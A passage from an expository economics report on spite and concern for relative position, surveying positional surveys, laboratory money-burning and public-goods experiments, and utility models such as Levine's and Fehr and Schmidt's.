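The carpenter can earn $200 by working on Saturday, though he would normally want at least $210 to give up the day. If he cared only about money and his free time, he would stay at home. The $200 also narrows the gap with his neighbour, which is worth another $50 to him, so he goes to work. He could instead do $300 of damage to the neighbour's car at a cost of $100, counting his time and the likely fine. With a θ of 0.2, he values the damage at $60, so he would do it only if it cost him less than that.

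Working or spending more is normally a better way to get ahead than harming a rival. The carpenter can spend a dollar he earns, but destroying a neighbour's dollar only improves his relative position. His own work also helps him against all his rivals at once, as in a contest, and gives the neighbour no reason to scratch his car in return. Harm becomes more tempting when he cannot better himself, for instance in a job with fixed pay, and when he gives up little by doing it, as he might by spreading a rumour.

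Someone who cares about rank can either raise his own payoff or lower a rival's. A man who wants to own the biggest boat in the harbour can buy a bigger one or sink any that is bigger than his. If he buys a bigger boat, the previous owner of the biggest one loses her rank, which is a positional externality, but she keeps her boat. If he sinks her boat and gains nothing except first place, that is spite. He will do this only if he prefers it, with its risk of prison, to paying for a bigger boat.

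Concern for relative position cannot explain every harmful act. In the carpenter's formula, θ stays below 1 however much weight he puts on the gap, so he would never pay more than a dollar to destroy a dollar, since that would leave him further behind. A driver who wrecks his own $30,000 car to do $5,000 of damage to a stranger's ends up $25,000 worse off relative to the stranger, so he can't have done it to get ahead.

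## Do people care about relative position, and would a selfish person have reason to?

Economists usually test for positional concern by describing two imaginary worlds and asking people which they would rather live in. Solnick and Hemenway (1998) put 12 such questions to 257 staff, teachers and students at Harvard's School of Public Health in *Is more always better?*, the best-known survey of this kind. Harvard Magazine's *Mansion on the Wrong Side of Town* prints the income question. Prices are the same in both worlds. In World A you earn $50,000 a year and others earn $25,000. In World B you earn $100,000 and others earn $200,000.

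Forty-eight per cent of respondents chose World A, where they would have given up half their income to be ahead of other people. Homo economicus would choose World B. In the formula with the spite weight θ, someone prefers World A only if 50,000 − 25,000θ is more than 100,000 − 200,000θ, which requires θ to be above about 0.29.

The answers depended on the good. Given a similar choice about holidays, 85 per cent took the longer holiday, even though others would have longer ones still. People cared most about position in looks and intelligence, and more when choosing for a child than for themselves. Hemenway suggested that position matters most for things like money that help people get other things, and less for things they enjoy for their own sake. The blog post *Mea Culpa* summarises a 2005 follow-up, in which health and safety were among the items where position mattered least.

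### Surveys in other countries

Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2005), in *How Much do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?*, found in Costa Rica that most people cared about both the absolute amount they had and how it compared with what others had. Relative position mattered even for holidays and insurance, and the absolute amount mattered even for cars and housing. According to Mageli (2021), in *Levels and Subjects*, people in such surveys commonly care more about their relative position in cars, houses and personal qualities than in leisure.

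Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, questioned 1,552 people in Germany and also let them say that they had no preference. Four of their six questions were:

| | World A | World B | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly net income | You get €3,000, others €2,000 | You get €4,000, others €6,000 | 33% chose A |
| Weekly working hours | You work 38, others 41 | You work 35, others 32 | 25% chose A, 51% chose B |
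| Debt | You owe €400,000, others €600,000 | You owe €300,000, others €200,000 | 16% chose A, 46% chose B |
| Your child's IQ | Your child has 100, others' children 90 | Your child has 110, others' children 120 | More people chose A than B |

A German respondent needed a θ of only 0.25 to choose World A for income, yet a smaller share chose it than at Harvard. The samples differed and the Germans had a third option, so the percentages are weak evidence of how many people care about rank. The order of the goods is more consistent, with income and intelligence near the top and free time near the bottom.

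Behringer and her colleagues checked whether people who choose World A really are comparing themselves with others. They scored each person from 1 to 7 on how much that person reported making such comparisons. Each extra point went with a rise of about 4 percentage points in the chance of choosing World A for income or a child's IQ, and about 2 percentage points for working hours. There was no clear link for debt. But some people had other reasons. Those who believed that success takes hard work were more likely to choose the longer working week, perhaps because they like working.

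Someone might also choose World A because he dislikes inequality and the gap between him and the others is smaller there. Mageli therefore added a third world, in which everyone gets the same, to a survey of 1,119 Americans. When she doubled or quadrupled the amounts, the answers about income and test scores changed, but those about housing and holidays mostly did not.

### Do the surveys show what people would really do?

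Respondents in these surveys did not give up any money. In *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?*, Greene and Nelson (2007) ran their own surveys and found that the answers depended on how the questions were set up and how much respondents knew. They concluded that people's actual choices favour real income over relative income.

Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2025), in *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*, provide good evidence that people's answers depend on how they are asked. They offered Americans pairs of situations that differed in the person's own income, the average income in the country and what other people thought the person earned. When asked directly, people on average said they would prefer others to think them poorer. Another group earned a bonus for correctly guessing which situation most participants would choose, and their guesses implied that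 people want to look richer.

In the version with the bonus, people would on average give up 0.164 per cent of their income to lower the average income by 1 per cent, and 0.259 per cent to raise what others thought they earned by 1 per cent. Being richer than other people mattered at most a fifth as much as looking richer. About 59 per cent preferred a lower average income, while the other 41 per cent preferred a higher one, possibly because a richer country has better public services. But the bonus rewarded good guesses about other people, so this method works only if people assume that others want what they want.

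Some evidence from real choices also suggests that people care about rank. Bottan and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to move to areas where the average income is lower, and that they will pay for a premium credit card that shows others they are well off. Greene and Nelson are probably right that most people care more about how much they have than about their rank. Many people are glad to emigrate from a poor country to a rich one, even though they usually move down the income ranking. But they may still care about rank as well.

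Even if people answer honestly, these surveys are weak evidence of spite. A Harvard respondent who chose World A gave up $50,000 for a world in which everyone else earned $175,000 less. If there were only ten others, he would be paying less than three cents for each dollar they lost, and in a whole country he would be paying far less. So someone who would like the average income to be lower may be unwilling to pay more than a trivial amount to make one particular person poorer.

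### Holding back when giving pays

Laboratory games can test whether people will give up real money for a better relative position. In Saijo and Nakamura (1995), *The "Spite" Dilemma in Voluntary Contribution Mechanism Experiments*, Japanese students played in groups of seven. Each student received 10 units per round and decided how many to keep and how many to put into a common fund. In one version, every unit in the fund paid 0.7 units to each of the seven, including the student who contributed it. A selfish student would contribute nothing, as with the street lamp.

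In the other version, every unit in the fund paid each student 1/0.7 units, or about 1.43. A selfish student would now contribute everything, because he gets back more than he puts in whatever the others do. But he would also be helping the other six. Suppose they contribute everything:

| The seventh student | His payoff | Payoff of each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Contributes all 10 units | 100 | 100 |
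| Keeps all 10 units | 95.7 | 85.7 |

A student who keeps his units loses 4.3, but each of the others loses 14.3, so he finishes 10 ahead of them instead of level. A student who cares only about finishing first should therefore contribute nothing. One who compares himself with the average of the other six keeps his units when his θ is above 0.3.

The students contributed less than the selfish amount of 10 in this version, and they fell short of it by at least as much as they exceeded zero in the version where giving was unselfish. Saijo and Nakamura concluded that the students put their ranking ahead of their earnings. *The Spite Dilemma Revisited* (Saijo, Shen and colleagues, 2007) estimates that the average contribution was below about 7.7 units when students had already played ten rounds of the other version, and below about 6.1 when they had not.

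That difference suggests that some students were confused and learned from practice. When giving paid, nobody could contribute more than 10, so every mistake looked like spite. But in the other version every mistake looked like generosity, and real generosity would have raised contributions further. If mistakes were equally common in both versions, something besides mistakes must have made students hold back when giving paid. That may not have been concern for rank, because the groups stayed together and saw the total after every round, so a student who saw a low total may have held back to get even.

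Other researchers have had mixed results with similar games. A Canadian team that used the same design found no spite, and a comparison of Japan, the Netherlands, Spain and the United States found only minor differences. When Saijo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 56 students in Shanghai, the Chinese students contributed more in both versions than the Japanese students had. Spite of this kind may depend on where the experiment is run, or the effect may not be very reliable.

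### When spite leads to more co-operation

In *Voluntary Participation and Spite in Public Good Provision Experiments* (2000), Cason, Saijo and Yamato ran a game with 100 students at two universities in Japan and two in the United States. Students played in pairs, and no two met more than once. Both players first decided whether to take part in paying for a shared good. Each then learned what the other had decided, and those taking part chose how much of their 24 units to contribute. A player who opted out still benefited from whatever the other contributed.

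If both players take part and are selfish, each contributes 8 units and earns 7,345 points. If only one takes part, her best contribution is 11 units, which earns her 2,658 points and the player who opted out 8,278. If both opt out, each earns 706. So a player earns more by opting out if the other takes part and then does what is best for herself.

Under the payoff formula, if she contributes 9 units instead of 11, she loses about 135 points and he loses about 2,370. That leaves him with about 5,907, less than he would have earned by joining in. A θ of 0.06 is enough to make this worthwhile for her.

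Japanese students were significantly more likely than Americans to do this. In the last third of the experiment, they were also more likely to take part, and their contributions became more efficient than the Americans', probably because opting out was no longer profitable. In *Non-excludable Public Goods Experiments*, Cason, Saijo and Yamato also found that free-riding declined over time in a similar game, and they attributed the decline to spite, not kindness.

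The students who cut their contributions lost points by doing so and would never meet the same opponent again, so homo economicus would not have done the same. But they were punishing someone who had refused to help, and may have acted out of anger at the refusal. The results are therefore weaker evidence than Saijo and Nakamura's about whether people care about relative position.

### Paying for a better rank

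A cleaner test is to show people their rank without attaching a prize to it. In *The Dark Side of Competition for Status* (Charness, Masclet and Villeval, 2014), people earned a flat wage for a task. Some learned how their performance compared with others', and some could also pay to reduce other people's output or inflate their own score.

Homo economicus would ignore the ranking and keep his money. But people worked harder on average when they knew their rank, though it earned them nothing extra. Some paid to damage other people's work, and some paid to make their own look better. *Competitive Preferences and Status as an Incentive* (Charness, Masclet and Villeval 2011), the earlier version of the study, reported that some of these people paid substantial amounts. When sabotage was possible, performance fell sharply.

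Charness and colleagues call the damage sabotage, but under this report's definitions it is spite. People probably did it mainly to move up the ranking, since some paid to raise their own scores instead, which they would have little reason to do if they only wanted to hurt someone. Most of the concern about rank in this experiment may even have been harmless, because working harder to rank higher doesn't destroy anyone's output.

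### How rank can get a selfish person more

Rank had no practical value in these experiments, but outside the laboratory it can help people get things they want. In a 1992 model by Harold Cole, George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite, people care only about their own consumption and their children's welfare, but they still compete over relative wealth because it determines whom their sons marry. Postlewaite's *Social Norms and Preferences* (2010) gives a simple version of the model.

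All the fathers start with the same wealth, and each decides how much to leave to his son. The women of the son's generation each own a different amount of something they cannot sell. Married couples share everything, so everyone wants a rich partner. The richest man marries the richest woman, the second-richest man marries the second-richest woman, and so on. The model treats men and women differently only to keep the mathematics simple. A father chooses his bequest b to maximise

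u(Ak − b) + β[u(Ab) + F(b)]

Here k is his starting wealth, A is the rate at which wealth grows, and u is the satisfaction he gets from consumption. β is the weight he puts on his son's welfare. F(b) is the share of sons who inherit b or less. This is the son's rank, and the model measures the women's property so that it also equals what his wife brings. The father increases his bequest until

u′(Ak − b) = βA u′(Ab) + βF′(b)

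The left side is what he gives up by leaving a little more. The first term on the right is the value of the extra money to his son, and the second is the value of the better marriage it brings. If bequests did not affect marriages, the second term would disappear and he would leave less.

Suppose each father has $200,000, savings earn no interest, and he values a dollar his son enjoys at 50 cents. If bequests did not affect marriages, he would leave his son nothing. Now suppose the value of the women's property is spread evenly between $0 and $100,000.

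The fathers cannot all leave the same amount, because any one of them could then leave a dollar more and move his son to the top. Their bequests therefore spread out until no father can do better by changing his:

| Bequest | Father keeps | Son's wife brings | Worth to the father |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| $50,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 + half of $100,000 = $200,000 |
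| $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 + half of $200,000 = $200,000 |

The fathers don't care about rank for its own sake, though an economist who saw only their bequests might think they enjoyed having sons richer than their neighbours' sons. They would be better off if they could agree to ignore rank. If nobody left anything and couples matched at random, the average wife would bring $50,000 and the average father would have the equivalent of $225,000. The sons, however, gain from the competition because they inherit more.

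By the same reasoning, a father has a selfish motive to harm a rival. Suppose there are ten families, and each step up the ranking brings a wife with $10,000 more. If a father could secretly destroy the inheritance of the boy one place above his son, his son would move up one place, which is worth $5,000 to him. He would pay anything less than that to do it, and because he would gain from it, this would be sabotage rather than spite.

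A selfish person might also gain from caring about rank by getting better terms from an employer. In Ramalingam (2009), *"Endogenous" Relative Concerns*, two workers choose how much to care about their relative performance before a firm offers them contracts. The less able worker chooses to be competitive, and the more able one chooses to want the other to do better. Caring about rank makes the job less attractive to the workers, so the firm has to offer better terms, and both workers end up with more. Similarly, the orchard owner would gain if thieves knew he was vengeful. For this to work, people must be able to choose their feelings, and the firm must know what they have chosen.

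### What money can't buy directly

Postlewaite argues that rank matters in this way only when people cannot simply buy what they want. If wives had a price, a father would need to know only that price, not how much other fathers were leaving. His other examples include a dinner invitation to the White House, a seat on a university's board and the best seat in church. Money helps people get these things, but they can't buy them directly. He admits that economists have not yet explained very well why people don't sell them.

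Rank does not have to depend on wealth, either. In a version of the model with infinitely many generations, men inherit a rank that has nothing to do with money, and the highest-ranking men marry the richest women. If a rich woman instead marries a richer man of lower rank, their son loses his rank and will have to marry a poorer woman, so she may do better to follow the custom. Fathers then have no reason to save for their sons' marriages, and they leave smaller inheritances.

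People can therefore compete to be rich in one society but not in another, even if both have the same wealth and the same people, who all care about the same things.

### Why not just assume that people like status?

Postlewaite (1997), in *The Social Basis of Interdependent Preferences*, objects to putting rank directly into the utility function, although doing so would be simpler than modelling marriages. Economists who may add whatever they like to people's preferences can explain any behaviour. They can say that people who save a lot want to be richer than their neighbours, and that people who save little want to be admired for their leisure.

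If people want rank only for what it gets them, they should spend less on showing off where being rich brings few invitations or good marriages. Postlewaite also expects people to spend more on cars in big towns than in small ones, where neighbours already know how rich they are, and newcomers to spend more than established residents. Postlewaite, Mailath and Cole derive this kind of showing off in *Incorporating Concern for Relative Wealth Into Economic Models*, from a model in which people cannot see one another's wealth. Postlewaite admits that comparing towns would not settle the matter, because people who like expensive cars may choose to live in big towns.

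He compares this with a taste for hamburgers. An economist predicting how a price rise will affect hamburger sales can take the taste as given, because it will not change much in the meantime. A concern for rank may change, for instance when a new tax makes wealth more equal and the competition for rank fiercer.

The theory is harder to test than this suggests, because it allows societies to rank people in different ways. If people in some country don't compete over wealth, economists can say that they rank one another by birth instead. To test the theory properly, economists have to find out what rank depends on and what people gain from it before looking at how people behave.

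Some survey results fit Postlewaite's approach. People cared more about their relative income than about their relative holidays, and income is more useful for getting other things. They also cared more about looking rich than about being richer, which makes sense if they want other people to treat them well.

But Postlewaite accepts that people probably also care about rank directly. Someone who beats the record in an online game may be delighted even if nobody else will ever know. He also describes an experiment by Nadège Bault, Giorgio Coricelli and Aldo Rustichini in which people chose between lotteries and rated how they felt about the result. Losing felt worse when another player had done well, and winning felt better when the other player had done badly, though the other player's result didn't affect their own payoff. It is also hard to see what the people who paid for a better rank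 under a flat wage could have gained besides the rank itself.

He suggests that parenting might link the two explanations. Parents who care only about how well off their children will be may teach them to want to do better than others, in case the children are too lazy or short-sighted to see what rank can bring. The children would then want rank for its own sake, and might pay for it even in a laboratory where it is useless. If rank came to matter less in the society, the next generation of parents could stop teaching children to want it.

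## How is spite written into a utility function, and is it still rational?

To predict spite, an economist has to write it as a formula. The simplest uses a fixed spite weight θ, under which a person pays $1 to destroy $5 of a stranger's money if his θ is above 0.2. Most formulas let θ change with what the other person is like, who is richer, or who did what to whom. Several of these can explain why people refuse money in the ultimatum game, but they make very different predictions for the $10 game when only one of the two strangers can burn money.

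### Levine's nice and nasty people

Levine wanted one formula to cover both the people who refuse money in ultimatum games and the people who give to common funds. Each player maximises

own money + [(a + λb) / (1 + λ)] × other player's money

The player's attitude to others, a, lies between −1 and 1 and is positive for an altruist, zero for a selfish person and negative for a spiteful one. The other player's attitude is b, and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much b matters. The spite weight is the negative of the term in square brackets.

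If λ is zero, a player treats everyone alike, and if it is higher, he is kinder to nice people and harsher to nasty ones. Players know how common each attitude is but can't see anyone else's, so they judge one another by their actions. A proposer who demands $7 out of $10 looks nasty, and even a fairly mild responder may want to hurt her.

Levine estimated the weights from the last round of Roth's ultimatum experiment. He sorted the demands into three sizes, about $5, $6 and $7, and assumed that each came from a different type of person, which gave him 28 per cent altruists, 52 per cent "normal" people and 20 per cent spiteful. About 80 per cent of responders accepted the $6 demand, so he concluded that only the spiteful refused it. The 65 per cent who accepted the $7 demand would be all the altruists and most of the normal people. If some normal people accepted the $3 this left them and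 others refused it, they must have been close to indifferent, which means a spite weight of 3/7 towards anyone who demanded $7.

A fixed weight cannot explain this. Normal people demanded $6 as proposers, but if they had a θ of 3/7 towards everybody, they would have done better by demanding $7. Demanding $6 would be worth 0.8 × (6 − 3/7 × 4) = $3.43 to them, and demanding $7 would be worth 0.65 × (7 − 3/7 × 3) = $3.71, even though responders refuse it more often. Levine therefore needed λ, which lets a person be fairly mild towards strangers and still punish a greedy one. Several sets of numbers fitted, and he chose a λ of 0.45, with attitudes of −0.9 for spiteful people and −0.22 for normal ones.

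Levine could learn little from responders' refusals about how altruistic the altruists were, so he used results from the centipede game, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey had run as an experiment. Two players take turns. Each can take most of a sum of money and leave the other a fifth, or pass, which doubles the sum. At the last move, a player can take $3.20 and leave $0.80, or pass and get $1.60 while the other gets $6.40. Homo economicus would take the $3.20, so by backward induction the first player would take the money at the first move. In the experiment, 18 per cent of the players who reached the last move passed, giving up $1.60 so that the other could have $5.60 more. That implies an attitude of at least 1.60/5.60, or 0.29, which Levine assigned to all the altruists.

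He then had no numbers left to adjust, so the earlier moves were a real test of his model. Players fell short of their best choices by an average of about 1.5 cents a game under his model, compared with 14.5 cents under the selfish model.

The same weights fit the results well in an experiment by Mark Isaac and James Walker, in which students could contribute to a common fund. The weights imply that altruists should contribute everything in two versions of the game and that nobody should contribute in the other two. In the final round, students contributed 29 and 24 per cent of the maximum in the first two versions, and 7 per cent and nothing in the others. However, the groups stayed together throughout, which the model does not account for.

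Spite makes no difference in some markets. In another of Roth's experiments, nine buyers bid for one item, and the price soon rose to almost its full value of $10, as the selfish model predicts. A spiteful buyer might want to keep the seller and the other buyers from gaining, but bidding low would not stop the sale, because somebody else would buy the item.

### Would most people really hurt a stranger?

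In the $10 game, a player knows nothing about the stranger, so he assumes the stranger has the average attitude, which is −0.21 on Levine's estimates. That gives a spiteful person a θ of 0.69 and a normal person a θ of 0.22, while an altruist would rather help. Spiteful and normal people, who make up 72 per cent of the population, should therefore pay $1 to destroy $5. If the price rose to $1.10, only the spiteful 20 per cent would still pay.

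Rotemberg (2006), in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, finds this hard to believe because Levine's numbers imply that 72 per cent of people would give up more than 25 cents to make a stranger lose a dollar, and that 20 per cent would give up over 95 cents. He seems to have left out the division by 1 + λ, since Levine's formula gives 22 and 69 cents, but his objection also holds with these smaller figures. Someone with a θ of 0.69 would do $300 of damage to a stranger's car if he expected it to cost him less than about $200 in fines and trouble. The police catch few vandals, so Rotemberg argues that there would be vandalism everywhere if a fifth of the population felt this way.

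*Social Preferences* (Charness and Rabin, 2000) provides direct evidence on Levine's estimate that a fifth of people are spiteful. Subjects chose between 200 units for themselves with 800 for another player, and nothing for either. Choosing nothing costs a subject 25 cents for every dollar it takes from the other player, so Levine's spiteful fifth should choose it. None of the 36 subjects did. If a fifth of people were that spiteful, the chance that none of the 36 would choose it is about one in 3,000. When the other player had first turned down an even split, 6 of 58 subjects chose nothing for both. Charness and Rabin advise some caution because their subjects retaliated less than people had in earlier experiments.

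Levine reported two failures of his model. It predicts that nobody will give money away in a dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide a sum, but many people do. And in a four-person experiment by John Van Huyck and others, players could be spiteful as well as generous, but they showed very little spite. Levine suspected that people not only draw conclusions about others' character but also retaliate for what others have done to them. He proposed a test in which one player could cheaply destroy another's money with no earlier move by anyone. By his estimates, at least 20 per cent of players should do it.

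### Envy without spite

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, start from a dislike of inequality. With two people, their formula is

U = own payoff − α × (how far he is behind) − β × (how far he is ahead)

Only one of the last two terms applies at a time. The parameter α measures envy, and β measures guilt at having more than others. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least zero and below 1, and that people mind having less at least as much as they mind having more.

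Suppose a man has $10 and a stranger has $20, and each dollar he is behind bothers him as much as losing α dollars. If he pays $1 to destroy $5 of the stranger's money, they end up with $9 and $15, so he is $6 behind instead of $10. This reduces his envy by 4α and costs him $1, so he does it if α is above 0.25.

If both start with $10, the same act leaves him with $9 and the stranger with $5. He was not behind, so he has no envy to relieve. He is now $4 ahead, and he must enjoy that lead enough to make up for the dollar he gave up, which requires a β below −0.25. Fehr and Schmidt rule out negative values of β, so in their model nobody burns the money of an equally rich stranger, however envious he is. Starting both people with equal sums therefore separates envy from spite.

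This works only if the stranger cannot burn money too. A man who expects the stranger to burn his money expects to end up with $5 against the stranger's $9 if he does nothing. If he burns the stranger's money too, they both end up with $4. Burning costs him a dollar but keeps him from falling behind, which is worth it if α is above 0.25. With an α of 1 and no guilt, he burns the stranger's money if he thinks there is more than a one in four chance that the stranger will burn his, so his fear of ending up behind may look like spite.

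Fehr and Schmidt write that people who enjoy being ahead "clearly exist", but leave them out because they would hardly change the outcome of the games in the paper. For example, a responder who gets less than half the money in an ultimatum game is never ahead, so his β does not matter. Leaving these people out is reasonable for those games but not for the $10 game, where the outcome depends on β.

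To match the rejected offers in ultimatum games, they assume that 30 per cent of people have an α of zero, 30 per cent 0.5, 30 per cent 1 and 10 per cent 4. At these values, 70 per cent of people would pay $1 to destroy $5 of a richer person's money, and the most envious 10 per cent would pay $1 to destroy as little as $1.25.

Rotemberg doubts that people refuse offers because they object to inequality. He cites an experiment by John Kagel and Katherine Wolfe in which a refusal sent money to a third person. Refusing could leave the responder further behind someone, yet responders refused about as often regardless of how much the third person got.

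Economists also use the word "spite" for what Fehr and Schmidt would call envy. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, show that in their model a person refuses positive offers only if he has some spite, meaning a dislike of being behind. Moral concern, modeled as asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way, cannot produce a refusal by itself, but it can raise the lowest offer a person will accept. Using data from another experiment, they find two types of people who would refuse low offers. One would keep everything in a dictator game, and the other would give away a substantial share. So some of the people who refuse are generous, and there is little reason to expect them to burn the money of a stranger who has no more than they do.

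### Shares, status and provocation

Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels proposed in 2000 that people care about their own money and their share of the total, and are happiest with an equal share. In the $10 game, each player starts with half the total. Burning $5 of the stranger's money would raise a man's share to 9/14, or 64 per cent, so he would lose money and move away from an equal share. If the stranger had $20, burning $5 would raise the man's share from 33 to 37.5 per cent, which he might pay for. In larger groups, the formula oddly implies that a man who resents a rich neighbour would be just as happy to burn a poor one's money, since his share depends only on his own money and the total.

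Charness and Rabin describe people with "competitive preferences", who maximise their own payoff minus θ times the average payoff of everyone else. With two players, this is the formula with a fixed θ. Charness and Rabin suspect that such people are less common than people who dislike inequality, but point out that the two are easy to confuse, because someone who harms a richer person may dislike the inequality or may be willing to harm anyone.

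In reciprocity models, people want to help those who have been kind to them and harm those who have not, even when this leaves them materially worse off. Rotemberg's version assumes that most people are slightly altruistic and expect the same of others. If someone shows that he is more selfish than that, they get angry and enjoy hurting him. This explains refusals of low offers without predicting vandalism. But to explain why some proposers make low offers that lose them money on average, Rotemberg has to assume that they like taking risks.

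One of Charness and Rabin's results supports the idea that people's choices depend on how others have treated them. Subjects received 400 units either way and decided whether another player got 400 or 750. When the other player had done nothing, 31 per cent chose 400, which harmed that player at no cost to themselves, though they may just have wanted equality. When the other player had passed up a chance to take 750 and leave the subject nothing, only 6 per cent chose 400.

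These are the predictions when only one person can pay $1 to destroy $5:

| Formula | Both start with $10 | He has $10, the stranger has $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Homo economicus | Nobody burns | Nobody burns |
| Fixed spite weight | He burns if θ is above 0.2 | He burns if θ is above 0.2 |
| Levine | 72 per cent burn | 72 per cent burn |
| Fehr and Schmidt | Nobody burns | He burns if α is above 0.25 (70 per cent of people) |
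| Bolton and Ockenfels | Nobody burns | He burns if he cares enough about his share |
| Reciprocity, including Rotemberg | He burns only if the stranger has wronged him | He burns only if the stranger has wronged him |

In *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility*, Hirota (2025) proposes a stranger character, who values only the difference between what other people could have had by co-operating and what they actually get, and does not care how he compares with them. At any one moment he behaves like someone with the same spite weight towards everybody, but he may put off doing harm until there is more to destroy. Suppose he could wreck two partners' business this year, costing them $100, or next year, costing them $200, and he values a dollar of next year's damage at 90 cents. He would wait, and if the business were about to close on its own, he would pay up to $80 to keep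 it open. Hirota offers this as an idealised type, not a description of real people.

### Is a spiteful person irrational?

A man who always counts a dollar in his neighbour's pocket as a loss of 30 cents has consistent preferences, which is all that rationality requires. In *Negatively Interdependent Preferences*, Ok and Kockesen (2001) assume that people want a better position than their peers, add a few standard conditions on choice, and derive a formula in which well-being depends on relative income. Wanting to be ahead can therefore be rational, though this doesn't show that people who harm others actually have consistent preferences.

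Economists can check whether a person's choices are consistent without knowing what he wants, by comparing what he chose with what he turned down. If he picks A when he could have had B, he reveals that he likes A at least as much as B. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, says that if his choices reveal this, directly or through a chain of other choices, he must never pick B when he could have had A with some of his budget left over. Hal Varian, building on work by Sydney Afriat, showed that choices from ordinary budgets satisfy GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function could have produced them.

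Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, applied this test to 176 students. Each student divided tokens between himself and an anonymous stranger in a series of tasks, and the value of a token to each of them varied by task. In one task, a student had 40 tokens, each worth 3 points to him if he kept it or 1 point to the stranger if he passed it on. In another, each token was worth 1 point to him or 3 to the stranger.

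Suppose someone dividing tokens with a stranger keeps 5 in the first task, which gives him 15 points and the stranger 35. In the second task he keeps 35, which gives him 35 points and the stranger 15. In the first task he could have had 36 points with 28 for the stranger, which is more for both than what he chose in the second. In the second he could have had 16 points with 72 for the stranger, which is more for both than what he chose in the first. A consistent person who prefers having more points to hand out could not make both choices.

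Of the 176 students, 18 broke at least one consistency rule, but for most of them a tiny change in one choice would have removed the problem. Only three had serious violations, so over 98 per cent were consistent or very nearly so. On the eight tasks that most students did, 78 per cent of people choosing at random would have failed the test, so it was not too easy to pass. The students' preferences differed widely, with 40 keeping every token, 25 always making the payoffs equal, and 11 giving each token to whoever would get more from it.

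These tasks can't distinguish spite from selfishness, because a spiteful student would keep every token, just as a selfish one would. Andreoni and Miller therefore gave the last group of 34 students five extra tasks, in which the division was fixed and the student chose what each token was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. If he had 10 tokens and the stranger had 130, a value of 10 cents would give him $1 and the stranger $13. If he chose 6 cents instead, he would lose 40 cents and the stranger would lose $5.20.

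| Student's tokens | Stranger's tokens | Students who set the value below 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 10 | 1 of 34 |
| 110 | 20 | 3 of 34 |
| 50 | 50 | 2 of 34 |
| 20 | 110 | 8 of 34 |
| 10 | 130 | 7 of 34 |

Andreoni and Miller report that eight students, or 23 per cent, gave up their own money to reduce someone else's. Most of the harm happened when the stranger had far more than the student, which looks like envy, but that was also when harm was cheapest. Destroying a dollar cost less than 8 cents in the last task, compared with $13 in the first. A student with a fixed θ of 0.2 would also have spared the stranger in the first three tasks and harmed him in the last two. Separating the two explanations would require a task in which someone already ahead can do harm cheaply.

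Both formulas predict too much destruction here. Levine's estimates imply that 72 per cent of the students should have set the value at zero in the last two tasks, and Fehr and Schmidt's imply 70 per cent. Only about a fifth reduced it at all, which is close to the size of Levine's spiteful group, and only one student ever chose zero. Both formulas are linear, so a person who gains from destroying the first dollar gains just as much from destroying the last. The students who destroyed money generally seem to have been satisfied with destroying part of it.

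Andreoni and Miller found that four of the eight students were consistent, in the sense that a single well-behaved ranking could explain all of a student's choices. Most people in the study made consistent choices about sharing, but the evidence for consistent spite comes from these four students.

Anger makes consistency harder to judge. If a woman leaves a colleague's money alone on Monday, and he insults her before she burns it on Tuesday, her choices seem inconsistent only if the two days count as the same situation. She may prefer to hurt people who insult her, and then her choices are consistent. Andreoni and Miller allow for this by letting preferences vary with the setting. But if economists can treat any two situations as different, they can make anyone's choices look consistent.

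### Does a theory that allows any preference predict anything?

Postlewaite's complaint about putting rank into the utility function also applies to spite. Sobel states the complaint as "The theory explains everything, therefore it explains nothing".

GARP alone rules out some behavior, as the random choosers show, but it doesn't predict whether people will do harm. Someone who burns money at every opportunity and someone who never does both pass.

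Sobel replies that the theory of selfish people who meet repeatedly can also fit almost anything, yet economists don't give it up. A particular model with particular numbers can be wrong, whichever theory it comes from. He adds that economists should get their explanations from a small number of such models, so that they can't invent a new one for each experiment.

Lombardi and Tonin (2018), in *On Trade in Bilateral Oligopolies with Altruistic and Spiteful Agents*, model a market with two traders on each side, where every offer benefits the traders on the other side. If both traders on one side put a θ of 0.5 on each trader on the other, the only equilibrium in their example is one where nobody trades, although trade would bring large gains. But spite changes nothing in Roth's market, because no single buyer can stop the sale.

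The range of weights that an economist allows also matters. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) uses the same kind of linear formula but, for simplicity, requires the weight on the other player's payoff to be zero or positive. This rules out spite by assumption, so the model cannot be evidence that people are not spiteful. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) fits a formula with seven parameters to people's choices and finds that a third of them put a negative weight on the other person's payoff. But 11 per cent also had a negative estimated weight on their own payoff. Few people want less money, so some of the apparent spite may come from fitting the formula to people's mistakes.

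One way to make the theory testable is to use the same weights in different games. Levine admits that when his first model failed he "simply introduced a new parameter", λ, which any theory could do. His argument became stronger when he applied the same numbers to the centipede game, and weaker when they failed in the dictator game. Fehr and Schmidt similarly took their weights from ultimatum games and calculated that 61 per cent of four-person groups could keep everyone contributing to a common fund if members could punish free riders. In the experiment, about 80 per cent of people contributed fully. They also suggest a stricter test, estimating each person's α and β in one game and checking whether they predict what the same person does in another.

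Prices provide a second check. Anyone who pays $1 to destroy $5 because of a fixed θ should also pay 50 cents to destroy it. If he won't pay $1 to destroy $5, he shouldn't pay $1 to destroy $3. No fixed spite weight could explain someone who did the opposite in either case. If people burned money equally often at any price, the money they destroyed would probably not be what they cared about.

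## How often do people pay to harm others when they gain nothing?

Economists look for spite by giving people money and letting them pay to destroy someone else's. In the first of these money-burning games, most people paid to do so. Later experimenters removed possible reasons for burning one by one, and in the strictest tests only a few per cent still paid.

### Burning undeserved money

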